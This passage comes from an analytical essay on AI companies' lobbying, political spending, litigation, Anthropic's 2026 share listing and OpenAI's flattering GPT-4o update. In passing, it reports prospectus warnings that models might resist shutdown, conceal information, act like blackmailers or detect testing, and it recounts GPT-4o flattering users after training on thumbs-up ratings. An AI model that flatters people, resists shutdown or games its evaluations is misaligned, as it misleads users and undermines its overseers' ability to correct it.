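| EU AI Act, rules for the most capable general-purpose models (2024) | Test models, reduce serious risks, report serious incidents | Mainly developers of models trained with over 10<sup>25</sup> calculations |
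| SB 1047, California (vetoed 2024) | Safety plan, ability to shut a model down, yearly outside audit | Developers of models that took over 10<sup>26</sup> calculations and $100 million to train |
| SB 53, California (2025) | Publish safety policies and risk assessments, report incidents, protect whistleblowers | Mostly developers above 10<sup>26</sup> calculations with over $500 million in yearly revenue |
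| RAISE Act, New York (signed 2025, in force from 2027) | Similar to SB 53, with faster incident reports | As signed, developers with over $500 million in yearly revenue |
| SB 315, Illinois (2026) | Similar to SB 53, plus outside audits of whether companies follow their own safety policies | Only the very largest developers |
| SB 813, California (proposed 2025) | Voluntary certification by private bodies, with some protection from lawsuits in return | Developers that choose to be certified |
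| AB 1405, California (proposed 2025) | AI auditors must register with the state and meet standards of independence | Auditors |

None of the measures aimed at frontier models mainly burdens start-ups. SB 53's main provisions, for example, do not apply to a small firm that builds an app on Claude. Amodei cited this in KQED's *SF's Anthropic Backs California AI Safety Bill After Newsom Vetoed 1st Attempt*, saying that Anthropic did not want to stifle competition "or even just be accused" of it.

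A threshold can still hurt a challenger that has just crossed it, because fixed costs such as audits take up a larger share of a smaller company's revenue. But few developers both train models large enough to be covered and earn just over $500 million a year.

### What the companies asked for

The next table leaves out SB 813 and AB 1405, on which the four companies' own positions are unclear. A dash means there is no clear record of a company's position, often because trade associations do the lobbying.

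| | OpenAI | Anthropic | Google | Meta |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| EU AI Act | Sought lighter rules, later signed the code of practice | Signed the code | Sought lighter rules, later signed the code | Refused to sign the code |
| SB 1047 | Opposed | Sought changes, then gave qualified support | Opposed | Opposed |
| SB 53 | Lobbied against it | Supported | — | Lobbied against it |
| RAISE Act | Supported the final version | Criticised an early version, supported the final one | — | — |
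| SB 315 | Supported | Supported | — | — |

In a 2022 paper, OpenAI argued that GPT-3 was not in itself a high-risk system, and it wanted general-purpose models kept out of the high-risk category in the EU's AI Act. Time magazine obtained the paper from the European Commission and published it in June 2023, a month after Sam Altman had proposed to the US Senate that the government license the most powerful models. In May 2025 he told senators that requiring government approval before release would be disastrous. If he had wanted licensing as a barrier against smaller rivals, his support for it should have increased as OpenAI grew.

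In a July 2024 letter to Scott Wiener, the state senator who wrote SB 1047, Anthropic asked him to limit California's power to act against a developer before any harm had occurred, and to drop plans for a new oversight agency. *What could be more topical on the EAF*, a summary of a critic's case against Anthropic, says the company also opposed mandatory safety plans, whistleblower protections and a rule requiring cloud providers to check who their customers were. The critic connects the objection to the cloud rule to Amazon, which sells cloud computing and has invested in Anthropic.

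Legislators made several of the changes. According to Longterm Wiki's *Anthropic CEO Backs New California AI Legislation, with Some Reservations*, Amodei then concluded that the bill's benefits likely outweighed its costs. Governor Gavin Newsom vetoed the bill. Amodei later told KQED that the tests in the bill were too rigid for a fast-moving field and would have gone out of date.

Most of these changes would have eased the bill's burden on every developer it covered, including Anthropic's largest competitors. That fits resistance to regulation better than regulatory capture. Anthropic's defenders say the company was trying to weaken the bill enough for it to pass. The veto doesn't settle whether they are right, since a company can negotiate in good faith and fail.

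SB 53 required less of developers, but OpenAI still objected. Albergotti (2025) reports in *How California’s AI safety proposal could pose more risks* that the company warned lawmakers against creating the "CEQA of AI innovation". CEQA is a 1970 California environmental law that many people blame for the state's housing shortage. Anthropic backed the bill, arguing that it would formalise what it and other developers already did. If that is right, the law would require Anthropic to change little, and its support is only weak evidence that it acted on principle. It is still some evidence, because other developers with similar safety policies fought the bill.

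Winshell (2025) explains in *California AI Law Created Illusion of Whistleblower Protections* that late amendments to SB 53 reduced the number of employees its whistleblower provisions protect. The amendments alone do not show who wanted them.

In June 2025, Jack Clark complained that New York's RAISE Act was too broad and that its fines could endanger smaller companies. The version he was discussing applied only to developers that had spent more than $100 million on computing power to train frontier models, so it is hard to see which small companies he meant. *What could be more topical on the EAF* summarises a critic who calls his claim clearly false. Either way, the complaint is an odd one for a company that hopes to burden small rivals, but businesses that dislike a rule often cite its effect on small firms.

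The Illinois law is the clearest problem for the capture explanation. Transformer's *The campaign to stop federal AI laws is backfiring* describes it as the strictest in the country when it passed in May 2026. OpenAI and Anthropic endorsed it, even though only the largest developers have to pay for the audits. A network backed by Andreessen Horowitz, a venture capital firm that invests in many start-ups, opposed it, although start-ups were exempt. Transformer infers from the endorsements that the two developers did not expect compliance to be burdensome.

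The Information's *Anthropic Splits From Google, OpenAI Over State AI Safety Bill* reports that Anthropic disagreed with other large technology firms over a Massachusetts proposal. The proposal would require large developers to hire independent evaluators every four months to assess catastrophic risks. By then, Anthropic had begun asking states for more than transparency. Its head of state and local government relations, Cesar Fernandez, told WIRED that self-reporting was "no longer sufficient" for the most powerful systems.

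### Federal rules that would override state laws

A federal law can override state laws on the same subject, which is called preemption. In March 2025 OpenAI asked the White House to shield AI developers from state rules. Google also wanted a federal approach to replace state rules. When Congress considered a ten-year ban on state AI regulation that spring, Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, argued against it in The New York Times. The Senate later voted 99 to 1 to remove the ban.

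The companies that would save money if SB 53 or SB 315 were cancelled are the largest ones. Supporters of preemption say that start-ups cannot cope with fifty sets of rules, which may be true of AI rules that apply to everyone but isn't a good argument for cancelling these two laws. Seeking to preempt them looks like resistance to regulation unless the federal replacement is at least as strict.

Anthony Cimino, Anthropic's head of federal affairs, says the company has held since 2024 that Congress should override state safety laws only if it passes a very strong national standard. In October 2026 Politico published a draft bill that Anthropic had been showing to a few congressional offices, so people could compare that position with the bill's text. The obvious bill to compare the draft with was the FRONTIER Act, which Jay Obernolte, a Republican, and Lori Trahan, a Democrat, had introduced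 in the House in July.

Hashim (2026), in *Anthropic’s weak AI bill undermines its ‘safety first’ approach*, found that both bills would override the frontier AI laws of California, New York and Illinois, but that Anthropic's was weaker in several ways:

- Independent evaluators could certify themselves, without a licence or federal standards. Charlie Bullock of LawAI, a legal research group, expected them to compete by offering cheap and undemanding audits.
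- The Commerce Department would have to persuade a federal court before it could block a model. The court would owe no deference to the department or the evaluators, and would have to consider the harm that blocking might do to the developer.
- State legislatures and courts could not suspend a model because of catastrophic risk.
- The department could never write standards for evaluators or define what makes a model safe, so only Congress could tighten the rules.

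According to Mother Jones' *Anthropic's AI safety bill has an alarming threshold for government action* (2026), the government could block a model under the bill only if it posed a foreseeable and imminent risk of more than $1 billion in damage, or of killing or seriously injuring more than 50 people. The danger would also have to involve a biological weapon, a cyberattack or a model escaping its developer's control.

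The draft also had stricter parts. It would let a court stop a company from using a dangerous model internally, which matters if developers keep their best models to themselves. Hashim also praises its provisions on companies' security and on AI that automates AI research. Bullock, quoted in thezvi's *Leaked Anthropic Draft AI Regulatory Bill Is Unacceptable and Troubling*, called it "a pretty reasonable AI safety bill" overall and said that other frontier developers had not gone as far.

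He also suggested a reason for the weak shutdown power that has little to do with sales. A company that the president dislikes might fear giving his officials an easy way to close it down. Anthropic had grounds for this fear, since it was in a legal fight with the administration over military uses of Claude, and the government had already issued an export-control directive to suspend access to two of its models, Fable 5 and Mythos 5. Protecting itself in this way is still self-interest, but a company without shareholders might have the same fear.

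David Sacks objected from the opposite direction. According to iXBT, a Russian technology site, he said that the draft set a lower threshold for what counts as a frontier model, which could bring in much of Silicon Valley and harm start-ups. He had made this accusation against Anthropic before, but now he tied it to a specific clause. If he reads the clause correctly, the draft would extend duties to smaller developers while making it hard for the government to stop a large one, as the capture explanation predicts. A lower threshold also has an innocent rationale, because models are becoming cheaper to train and a small developer may soon be able to build a dangerous one.

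### Whether Anthropic weakened bills that it supported

*The MisAnthropic Statement* alleges self-serving lobbying but does not name the bills involved. The Center for AI Safety's allegation in Mint concerns California and New York.

The allegation is partly right. Anthropic did try to weaken SB 1047, as its letter shows, and Clark criticised the early RAISE Act. But Anthropic did not claim to support SB 1047 as it stood in July 2024. Its offer was to support the bill if Wiener changed it, and the letter soon became public. Wiener himself had little complaint about the company a year later. He told KQED that it could be hard to know where AI companies would come down on safety, but "never Anthropic". (A senator has reason to be polite to the main corporate supporter of his bill, though he had no need to go that far.)

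The federal draft is better evidence for the charge than either state bill. Anthropic had publicly supported the California, New York and Illinois laws, but it was privately offering Congress a text that would replace much of them. When it endorsed SB 53 in September 2025, Anthropic wrote that regulators should be able to update rules as the technology advances, but thirteen months later its draft gave federal regulators almost no power to do so. Wiener was among the critics of this draft.

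thezvi, in *Anthropic Does Not Understand Why Its Draft Bill Was Unacceptable and Troubling*, reproduces Cimino's answer. He said that the draft turned ideas Anthropic had advocated for months into legal language and did not contain everything the company wanted. Some members of Congress would not vote for a safety law that left state rules untouched, so preemption was part of the price. He promised to revise that section, to reconsider the thresholds and to look for ways to stop developers from shopping for lenient evaluators.

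Cimino also said that Anthropic had taken the danger threshold from Californian law. The numbers do match SB 53, which defines a catastrophic risk by 50 deaths or $1 billion in damage, as AI News' *Anthropic backs California's AI safety bill SB 53, breaking with tech opposition* notes. But SB 53 uses them to define the disasters that companies must plan for, while Anthropic's draft uses them to limit when the government may step in, so a high threshold protects the developer. The attack on Hugging Face by OpenAI's agents in July would have fallen below that threshold.

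Anthropic did not immediately respond to the MisAnthropic statement, according to The National's *Anthropic IPO not worth 'risking lives of loved ones', petitioners say* (2026). *Anthropic Versus Anthropic* reproduces Amodei's October list of acts that cost the company money, which includes SB 53. SB 53 is one of the weaker items because Anthropic itself argued that the law wrote existing practice into statute.

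### Political money

Political donors try to influence who gets elected, rather than persuade legislators as lobbyists do. US law lets super PACs, a type of political committee, raise and spend unlimited sums on elections if they do not coordinate with candidates. Three groups of AI donors spent heavily before the November 2026 midterm elections.

| Committees | What they want | Money | Main donors |
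| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Leading the Future and its affiliates | One national approach to AI and few restrictions | Over $125 million in commitments | Andreessen Horowitz and its two founders ($50 million); Greg Brockman, OpenAI's president, and his wife Anna ($25 million) |
| Public First Action | More government oversight of AI | $80 million raised | Anthropic (about half) |
| Meta's committees | Influence over state elections | $65 million, of which Meta took back $25 million | Meta |

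The amounts that donors gave to Leading the Future come from Federal Election Commission filings examined in Reuters' *OpenAI president seeks AI safeguards as group he funds opposes curbs* (2026). The total is less certain because it includes commitments, which may not be paid. Fox News' *AI power players pour cash into competitive primaries* (2026) reported over $125 million in commitments but only a little over $70 million in the bank at the start of the year. The Brockmans had planned to give another $25 million but backed out in September because the committee had become a "distraction" at OpenAI, according to Marketplace's *AI spending takes center stage ahead of midterms* (2026).

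Leading the Future opposes rules that "unduly constrain or delay AI development" and wants Congress to override state laws. Its advertisements often did not mention AI. The Los Angeles Times' *Tech titans pour $50 million into super PAC to elect AI-friendly candidates* (2026) describes a plan, copied from the cryptocurrency industry, to talk about subjects such as immigration and the economy instead. Scripps News' *AI interest groups pour tens of millions of dollars into 2026 election* reports that an affiliate, Think Big, spent over $8 million against Alex Bores, the sponsor of the RAISE Act, when he ran for Congress. Bores lost. The Daily Caller News Foundation's *So Much For ‘Leading The Future’* reports that most of the network's candidates in close races lost in November, although the network had spent most of its money on likely winners.

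OpenAI says the Brockmans gave in a personal capacity. That is legally correct, so the donation does not prove company policy, though it is some evidence of what the company's president wanted. While he was funding opponents of regulation, OpenAI was endorsing an audit law in Illinois, and he later signed the White House's voluntary safety accord on OpenAI's behalf. Brockman has written that supporting AI does not mean opposing regulation. Few of the regulations that Leading the Future fought would have put OpenAI at a disadvantage to a smaller rival, so the group's spending is poor evidence of capture. It is very good evidence of resistance to regulation among OpenAI's investors, since Andreessen Horowitz is one of them.

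Anthropic promised Public First $20 million in February, and its contributions had reached about $40 million by the autumn. The money went to candidates who want more oversight of companies like Anthropic. It could also have bought Anthropic goodwill and influence over the form of that oversight.

Spending on federal lobbyists is smaller. In 2025 Anthropic and OpenAI each disclosed roughly $3 million and Meta about $26 million. Mother Jones reports that Anthropic spent more on lobbying Congress in the first half of 2026 than in all of 2025. Companies must disclose which bills they lobby on but not whether they support or oppose them, so the totals indicate little beyond the scale of the lobbying. Some of it is ordinary business. For example, Anthropic spent at least $90,000 in California to promote policies favourable to data centres, which it needs to grow.

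### Capture, resistance or neither

Most of the record fits plain resistance to regulation. OpenAI, Google and Meta opposed SB 1047, which would have cost them money and spared small developers. OpenAI and Meta also opposed SB 53, which spared small developers too. Leading the Future and Meta's committees also spent money opposing regulation. Anthropic's proposed changes to SB 1047 fit this explanation, but its later support for the bill does not.

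Anthropic's support for SB 53 and the Illinois endorsements fit neither explanation well. The companies asked for rules that they would have to obey and most of their competitors would not. The capture explanation could be widened to include large rivals as well as smaller ones. Anthropic already does much of what these laws require, so they might cost a large but less careful rival such as xAI more than they cost Anthropic. But a safety report and a yearly audit are minor expenses for any company of that size, and OpenAI endorsed the Illinois law without Anthropic's reputation to exploit. A simpler possibility is that both companies found the rules inexpensive and thought that supporting them would help prevent worse ones.

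The leaked federal draft is the only example that comes close to regulatory capture, and only if Sacks is right about the threshold. Without a lower threshold, the draft is another case of a company resisting regulation, although this company usually asks for more regulation than its competitors do.

Amodei moved away from the draft on 30 November, eleven days after Anthropic's shares began trading. Common Dreams' *As Anthropic CEO Calls for AI Slowdown, Experts and Lawmakers Warn* summarises his new proposals, which include government power to block unsafe models and a possible wait of 60 to 90 days before a developer could use a powerful new model to build its successor. That wait would hurt Anthropic commercially, because the company tells investors that Claude's role in building the next Claude is a competitive advantage. It would also affect the leading developers first. So far the proposals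 exist only as an essay, as Anthropic's principles did before Politico published the draft. The relevant comparison is with the next bill that Anthropic's lobbyists take to Congress.

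## Court records, the Anthropic prospectus and investor reactions

The public saw Anthropic's draft bill because someone leaked it. Lawsuits reveal private documents more reliably than leaks do, because American courts let each side demand the other's emails and notes and question its executives under oath. A company that wants to sell shares to the public must also disclose its risks in writing, and investors can sue if it leaves out something important.

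Private papers are usually better evidence of motive than press releases because the writer has less reason to try to impress anyone. Any developer would tell the public that it needed investors to pursue its mission, but a founder who cared only about money would be less likely to write the same thing in a diary. Witnesses also have reasons to tell the truth, since lying under oath is a crime and the other side's lawyers may have an old email that contradicts them.

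An email to a co-founder may be a move in a negotiation, and a diary may record a passing thought. Lawyers also show the jury the documents that help their clients. The public can read what OpenAI's founders wrote to one another because one of them sued the others. The founders of Anthropic and Google DeepMind have not sued one another, so comparing the companies by their embarrassing emails will make OpenAI look worst, whether or not it is.

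### Musk v. OpenAI

Elon Musk helped found OpenAI, gave it $38 million and left in 2018. In 2024, a year after starting xAI, he sued OpenAI, Sam Altman and Greg Brockman, its president. He said they "stole a charity" by adding a for-profit arm, and accused Microsoft of helping them. The case went to trial in Oakland, California, in spring 2026. The evidence included hundreds of pages of private messages and meeting notes, as well as Brockman's diaries, according to *Musk loses case against OpenAI* (Gold and Delouya, 2026).

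The court records most relevant to motive date from 2017, when the founders were negotiating over a for-profit arm. They broadly agreed that OpenAI could not buy enough computing power with donations, but disagreed about who should be in charge. That September, Brockman and Ilya Sutskever, OpenAI's leading scientist, wrote to Musk that the structure he wanted could give him absolute control over a very powerful AI. In the same email, they asked Altman why he was so keen to be chief executive. Musk replied that he would stop funding OpenAI until they committed to remaining a non-profit, because otherwise he was a fool funding somebody else's start-up. Altman replied that he was still enthusiastic about the non-profit.

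Musk's side relied heavily on Brockman's private notes from that year. In them, Brockman asked himself what would bring him $1 billion. He also wrote that it would be wrong to take the non-profit from Musk by converting it without him, and that a promise to stay a non-profit would be a lie if they converted three months later. OpenAI said that Musk's lawyers had taken the notes out of context.

OpenAI's lawyers argued that Musk himself had pushed for a for-profit company that could compete with Google, and had left when he failed to gain control of it. They said his family office had registered a company for this purpose, according to Tom's Hardware's *Jury throws out Elon Musk's lawsuit against OpenAI*.

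Brockman's question about $1 billion is unusually direct evidence that one founder was thinking about his own wealth. It doesn't show that the founders would have kept OpenAI a pure non-profit if nobody could get rich. Musk, who was already very rich, told the others in late 2018 that OpenAI needed billions of dollars a year. The cost of computing power would probably have led them to some kind of for-profit arm anyway. Fear of Google was another reason, since they had started OpenAI partly to overtake it. The note about lying is better evidence about candour than about greed, because it shows Brockman worrying that a public promise might not last.

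OpenAI's lawyers gave a similar explanation for Musk's conduct, calling his suit "a hypocritical attempt to sabotage a competitor". Musk did have a motive, since OpenAI competes with his company xAI, and the exhibits include texts in which he and Mark Zuckerberg discussed buying OpenAI together. But he asked the court to send the more than $130 billion he was claiming to OpenAI's non-profit. That is evidence against the explanation that he simply wanted the money, but he could still have been acting out of rivalry, because the payment would have crippled OpenAI's for-profit company.

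On 18 May a nine-person advisory jury took less than two hours to agree that Musk had sued too late. California allows three years to sue for breach of charitable trust and two for unjust enrichment, and the jury found that Musk knew about the conduct by 2021. Judge Yvonne Gonzalez Rogers accepted the finding and dismissed his claims. According to CBS News' *Jury unanimously dismisses Elon Musk's lawsuit against OpenAI*, Musk called the ruling a "calendar technicality" and said he would appeal.

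The jury therefore never decided whether Altman and Brockman had betrayed the charity or why Musk sued, although OpenAI's lawyer said the verdict confirmed the charge of sabotage. Two law professors had testified that they saw nothing wrong with the for-profit arm, which had generated value for the non-profit. Their opinion is much more relevant to whether the arrangement was proper than to what the founders wanted from it.

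### The dismissal of Sam Altman

The lawsuit also produced sworn evidence about the OpenAI board's dismissal of Altman on 17 November 2023. The directors' only public explanation was that he had not been consistently candid with them. Nearly all the employees threatened to leave, and he had his job back within five days. Many outsiders guessed that a cautious board had tried to stop a chief executive who was rushing products to market.

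Sutskever, who was on the board and voted for the dismissal, described other grounds in a deposition in October 2025. He had written a 52-page memo for the independent directors in which he accused Altman of a pattern of lying and of setting executives against one another. Much of the material came from Mira Murati, then the chief technology officer, and some of it was second-hand.

The law firm WilmerHale, which investigated for OpenAI's next board, concluded in March 2024 that trust between Altman and the previous board had broken down, and that concerns about product safety or the pace of development had not caused his dismissal. OpenAI published only a summary of the firm's findings. Helen Toner, one of the directors who removed Altman, has said that he gave the board inaccurate information about the company's safety processes. Both accounts can be true if the directors' complaint was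 about honesty and safety was one of the subjects on which they thought him dishonest. A product-first explanation would also require evidence that he misled them in order to ship or sell sooner.

A financial motive is easier to find in Altman's return. Employees had been about to sell some of their shares at a price that valued OpenAI at roughly $86 billion, and his departure put the sale in doubt. They may also have wanted him back because they admired him or feared that the company would collapse. Sutskever testified that Toner said during the crisis that destroying OpenAI could be consistent with its mission. The directors had the legal power to put the mission ahead of profit, but it was of little use once the staff were ready to quit.

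### What Anthropic told investors

Reuters saw a confidential draft of Anthropic's prospectus in September 2026, and the company published the filing on 26 October. In it, Anthropic says advanced AI could pose "catastrophic or existential risks to humanity", particularly if people misuse it or let it act with too little supervision. Anthropic also says its models might resist being shut down, conceal information or behave in ways "resembling blackmail".

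The risk section's length drew nearly as much attention as its contents. The figures below come from *Risks spelled out for Anthropic investors include blowback from runaway AI* (Boston 25 News) and *Selling shares, warning humanity of existential risk* (Hindustan Times).

| Prospectus | Pages on risk | Total pages | Share |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Anthropic, September draft | about 80 | 261 | 31% |
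| Anthropic, public filing | 93 | 335 | 28% |
| SpaceX, which owns xAI | about 38 | 277 | 14% |

The September draft described the business in only 48 pages. In it, Anthropic admitted that a model may notice when the company is testing it, which makes the tests less reliable. The company also called safety work "resource-intensive", with unclear returns, but did not say how much it cost. Anthropic had said separately that about 6 per cent of the computing power for its AI research went to safety in a sample week in July.

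Risk sections in a prospectus describe threats to the investment, so they present even the worst dangers as business risks. Anthropic warns, for example, that a serious accident at any frontier developer could cause a public backlash and strict regulation that would hurt its own sales.

Journalists found the prospectus's warnings extraordinary compared with other companies' filings, but thezvi, who compared them with Anthropic's usual statements, thought the company was playing down the danger "quite a lot". In his reading, it mentions extinction only briefly, treats the control of AI as a fairly ordinary engineering problem, and understates its willingness to pay for safety. This fits poorly with the marketing explanation, since a company that thought fear of extinction attracted investors would be unlikely to tone it down in a prospectus.

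The founders tell investors that Anthropic is "deeply values-driven", and the company says its approach differs from a typical company's. Axios' *Anthropic IPO storylines to watch* (2026) suggested that Anthropic's status as a public benefit corporation might lead some investors to pay less for the shares. If so, keeping that status cost the company money. Kahawatungu's *Anthropic S-1 IPO Filing* (2026) reported that Anthropic also planned to put 5 per cent of its shares into a public benefit fund.

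The prospectus is less reassuring about the Long-Term Benefit Trust. In 2023, Vox's *The $1 billion gamble to ensure AI doesn’t destroy humanity* reported that the founders were ceding control of the board to outside experts with a limited financial interest in the company. Under the prospectus, however, the trust can't secure a board majority on its own. Thezvi thinks the trust looks like a good governance body, but not one designed for AI safety. Jarvis (2026) reports in *Anthropic's 'Existential Risks' Warning Sets Stage For AI IPOs* that Anthropic also warns that voting shareholders may struggle to replace directors.

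The passages about AI-assisted development reveal the most about what the company stands to gain. Anthropic describes a "virtuous cycle" in which each version of Claude helps to build the next, and presents it as a possible advantage over competitors. According to Mint, Claude was responsible for more than 90 per cent of the company's code contributions by September. The risk section describes the same process as a hazard. CBS News' *Anthropic's IPO filing lists 93 pages of risks* quotes the company as saying that a model could pass its flaws to later models in ways "difficult to detect or remediate", and that new models might arrive too fast for the company to evaluate.

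Anthropic therefore expects to make money from something it considers dangerous, which either a profit motive or fear of less careful rivals could explain.

### Why a warning in a prospectus costs little

US law requires companies to tell prospective shareholders about the main risks to their investment. Jay Ritter, an expert on share sales at the University of Florida, told CBS News that long lists of such risks are common. John Coffee, a securities lawyer at Columbia Law School, said in Hindustan Times that once the regulator has signed off on the disclosures, they limit Anthropic's liability for securities fraud if disaster strikes. They would not protect it in the same way from claims by people harmed by its products.

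Suppose a model escapes Anthropic's control and the shares collapse. If the prospectus mentioned this possibility, the company can tell a court that investors knew about it. Investors have a much better case if it didn't. An unnecessary warning might put off a few buyers, which is a much smaller risk than losing billions of dollars because a warning was missing.

A sincere company would therefore include the warning, and so would a cynical but well-advised one, so its inclusion barely helps distinguish between them. The warning is also poor evidence for the marketing explanation, because Anthropic had a legal reason to include it even if it expected the warning to put buyers off. Avoiding lawsuits is also a financial motive, but it is different from trying to impress customers.

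The law encourages some of the detail in the filing's risk warnings, because US courts have let investors sue companies that described a danger as hypothetical when it had already happened. Anthropic cites recent cybersecurity incidents in the filing, according to Hindustan Times' *Anthropic’s IPO filing warns of catastrophic AI risks to humanity* (2026), as cautious lawyers would have advised.

SpaceX's list may be shorter because the company also sells rocket launches and satellite internet, so AI is a smaller part of what its shareholders are buying. Its lawyers may also have been less cautious. The shorter list therefore doesn't prove that Anthropic is more worried than SpaceX.

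### The fall in AI shares on 14 September

If talk of AI's dangers raises a developer's value, share prices should rise after it. Amodei published his call for a slowdown on Saturday 12 September, and Altman and Musk agreed with him that weekend, before markets reopened on Monday. The closing figures below come from Xinhua's *U.S. stocks sink amid AI slowdown warnings* (2026), The News International's *AI stocks plunge worldwide as industry leaders call for development slowdown* (2026) and the Los Angeles Times' *Talk of AI pause slams Nvidia, AMD and Intel* (2026).

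| Index or share | Change on 14 September |
| --- | --- |
| S&P 500 | −0.5% |
| Nasdaq Composite | −0.6% |
| Nvidia | −3.3% |
| AMD | −4% |
| Intel | −6% |
| SoftBank, a large shareholder in OpenAI | −11% |
| Communication services companies in the S&P 500 | +2.8% |

Amodei's essay both warned of catastrophe and proposed a slowdown. Nvidia, AMD and Intel would sell fewer chips if developers slowed down, so the proposal alone is enough to explain the fall in their shares, even if every trader thought the talk of catastrophe was nonsense.

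Shares in the listed frontier developers, or in their listed parents, moved in different directions. Reuters' *Nasdaq drags on Wall St as AI slowdown fears hammer Nvidia, chipmakers* (2026) reported that Meta and Google's parent, Alphabet, were each up about 2 per cent in early trading, while The Straits Times' *Global AI stocks tumble as industry’s biggest names sound the alarm* (2026) reported that SpaceX was down 2.5 per cent. The gains don't necessarily support the idea that fear sells AI, because Meta and Alphabet spend enormous sums on chips and data centres, and investors may have hoped that a slowdown would let them spend less. Software companies that investors had expected AI to disrupt also rose.

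Other news was moving prices that day. Oil was above $100 a barrel, inflation had risen, and traders put the chance of an interest-rate increase that week at nearly 90 per cent. SoftBank's loss is particularly hard to interpret because Altman had just ruled out a listing in 2026, which meant SoftBank would have to wait longer to sell OpenAI shares on a public market.

Analysts disagreed about who would benefit. Gil Luria of D.A. Davidson gave a regulatory-capture explanation, telling the Los Angeles Times that Anthropic and OpenAI were now big enough to encourage regulation, control its form and so prevent competition. Joel Brookhart of SemiAnalysis expected no material slowdown. The Hindustan Times article that quoted Coffee argued that a pause would hardly reduce Anthropic's revenue, because its models were already good enough for most business customers. A pause might even help Anthropic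 if it also held back the makers of cheaper, freely available models.

An investor who agreed with Luria should have wanted to own more of Anthropic and OpenAI. Neither company had publicly traded shares, so the stock market could not show whether many investors wanted to.

### OpenAI's postponed listing

Altman announced the delay in an interview with Fortune. He said the company had to work out what the moment required "for safety and alignment", and called a 10 per cent chance of killing everybody by the end of the decade "unacceptable" (Ma, 2026, *Sam Altman confirms OpenAI won't go public this year*).

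OpenAI already had other reasons to wait. In May, PitchBook analysts suggested that the listing could slip into 2027 because of the company's costs and its $1.15 trillion of long-term spending commitments, according to Tom's Hardware. In June, the New York Times reported that OpenAI was leaning towards 2027, according to Hürriyet Daily News' *OpenAI will not go public this year* (2026). OpenAI's losses grew in the second quarter, while Anthropic made a small operating profit. OpenAI could also still raise money privately, and did so in November.

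Altman's explanation would be more credible if OpenAI were financially ready to go public in 2027 but waited because its safeguards weren't ready. If it went public early that year with the same safety problems unresolved, that would suggest costs and market conditions had mattered more.

### The price of Anthropic's shares

Estimates of Anthropic's value changed a good deal during 2026:

| Date | Value | Basis |
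| --- | --- | --- |
| May | $965 billion | Private funding round |
| Mid-September, after Amodei's essay | about $2 trillion | Press reports of the expected listing value |
| Late October | about $1.5 trillion | Some current and prospective investors |
| 18 November | about $1.5 trillion | Offer price of $83 a share |
| 19 November, opening | about $2 trillion | $111.50 a share |
| 19 November, close | about $1.75 trillion | $97.17 a share |

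Reports of a $2 trillion listing continued into early October, so the essay did not obviously scare investors away. *Anthropic opens books on AI's explosive growth and staggering costs* (Saini and Wang, 2026) reports that the estimate fell to $1.5 trillion within a week, after the company disclosed some financial details at an investor event. Share prices around the world were also falling as investors began to doubt that spending on data centres would pay off.

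Anthropic raised $81.3 billion by selling shares at $83 each, above its initial range of $70 to $78. Its founders sold more than 23 million shares in the offering, according to WGCU's *Investors scramble for a piece of AI giant Anthropic in blockbuster IPO* (2026). At $83 a share, that would have brought them about $1.9 billion.

Anthropic's revenue in the first half of 2026 was about 14 times what it had been a year earlier, which gave investors a simple reason to buy. A buyer impressed by that growth might have ignored the warnings or bought the shares despite them. Investors mostly raised commercial doubts, such as competition from cheaper models and the roughly $900 billion that Anthropic had committed to computing power and infrastructure.

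The first-day rise of 17 per cent is a poor measure of what Anthropic gained from its reputation. The company sold its shares at $83, so the gain between that price and the close, about $14 billion in all, went to the buyers. First-day rises are also common. SpaceX rose 19 per cent on its first day in June, according to Business Today's *Anthropic IPO* (2026), after a prospectus with far fewer pages of risks. Anthropic listed on a harder day, however, as the Nasdaq fell 2.3 per cent, according to Hindustan Times' *Anthropic’s Mega IPO Lives Up to Wall Street Hype*, partly reversing the usual enthusiasm for a large technology listing.

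One share sale is not enough to isolate the effect of Anthropic's warnings on its value, because nobody can observe the same company selling shares without them. Anthropic had warned of catastrophe for years while its revenue grew, its models improved and investors put large sums into AI. The offer price could have been $83 whether the warnings had added $100 billion to the company's value or removed $100 billion from it, because growth or market conditions could have made up the difference.

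### What a better test would involve

Economists usually approach such a problem with an event study, which compares a share's movement after some news with the movement they would have expected without it. Suppose that Nvidia normally moves by 1.5 per cent when the Nasdaq moves by 1 per cent (an invented figure). The Nasdaq's fall of 0.56 per cent on 14 September would then predict a fall of 0.84 per cent in Nvidia's shares. They fell 3.3 per cent, about 2.5 percentage points more. The researcher would compare that difference with Nvidia's ordinary daily swings, and repeat the exercise for many announcements so that the effects of unrelated news tended to cancel out.

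Nobody appears to have published such a study of developers' warnings. The closest work, *Are AI Risks Priced in the U.S. Stock Market?* (2026), uses 7,787 Wall Street Journal articles from 2016 to 2025 to measure news about different kinds of AI risk. It tests whether companies whose shares respond more to such news earn different average returns, and finds that the answer depends on the kind of risk. Misinformation was one kind that seemed to matter, but the news in that category included executive orders, state laws and companies' voluntary safety commitments, so investors may have been reacting to uncertainty about government policy. The study doesn't separate developers' warnings from other news, so it can't show whether a developer gains by issuing one.

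Anthropic now has a daily share price, so a researcher could test the marketing explanation directly by comparing how the price reacts to different warnings. Some warnings concern impressive abilities, such as finding security flaws, while others say that Claude deceived its users or evaded control. If only the first kind raised the price, the marketing explanation would gain some support, provided no new product or contract came on the same day. The researcher would still have to show that executives expected the gain and issued the warning to get it. A brief jump would do little for the founders personally, since they have agreed not to sell their remaining shares for up to a year, according to The Tech Portal's *Anthropic opens at $111.50, breaching $2Tn valuation, but has pared gains since* (2026).

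## Decisions in which caution and revenue conflicted

A single decision can show what a company was willing to give up, whereas its share price reflects many things at once. OpenAI and Anthropic each faced choices between caution and revenue in 2025 and 2026, and some of their employees faced similar choices. How much a company gave up is hard to judge, because a refusal can build its reputation, and a company that delays a model may be short of computing power or afraid of lawsuits.

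### The flattering version of GPT-4o

On 24 April 2025 OpenAI began giving users an updated version of GPT-4o, then ChatGPT's default model. The new version flattered people, validated their doubts, fuelled their anger and urged them to act on impulse, according to OpenAI's *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy* (2025). By Sunday 27 April the company could see that something was wrong, and on Monday it began restoring the previous version.

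The trouble came from a change in training. In reinforcement learning, a model writes answers, a scoring system rates them, and training makes answers like the highly rated ones more likely. OpenAI had added a score based on users' thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings, and people sometimes prefer answers that agree with them. OpenAI believes that this and other changes together weakened the influence of the main score, which had kept flattery in check.

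The company had several warnings and reassurances before the launch:

| Check | Result |
| --- | --- |
| Automated tests of skills and behaviour | Generally good |
| Trial with a small number of users | They seemed to like the new version |
| Hands-on testing by expert staff | Some felt the behaviour was slightly off, but nobody explicitly flagged flattery |
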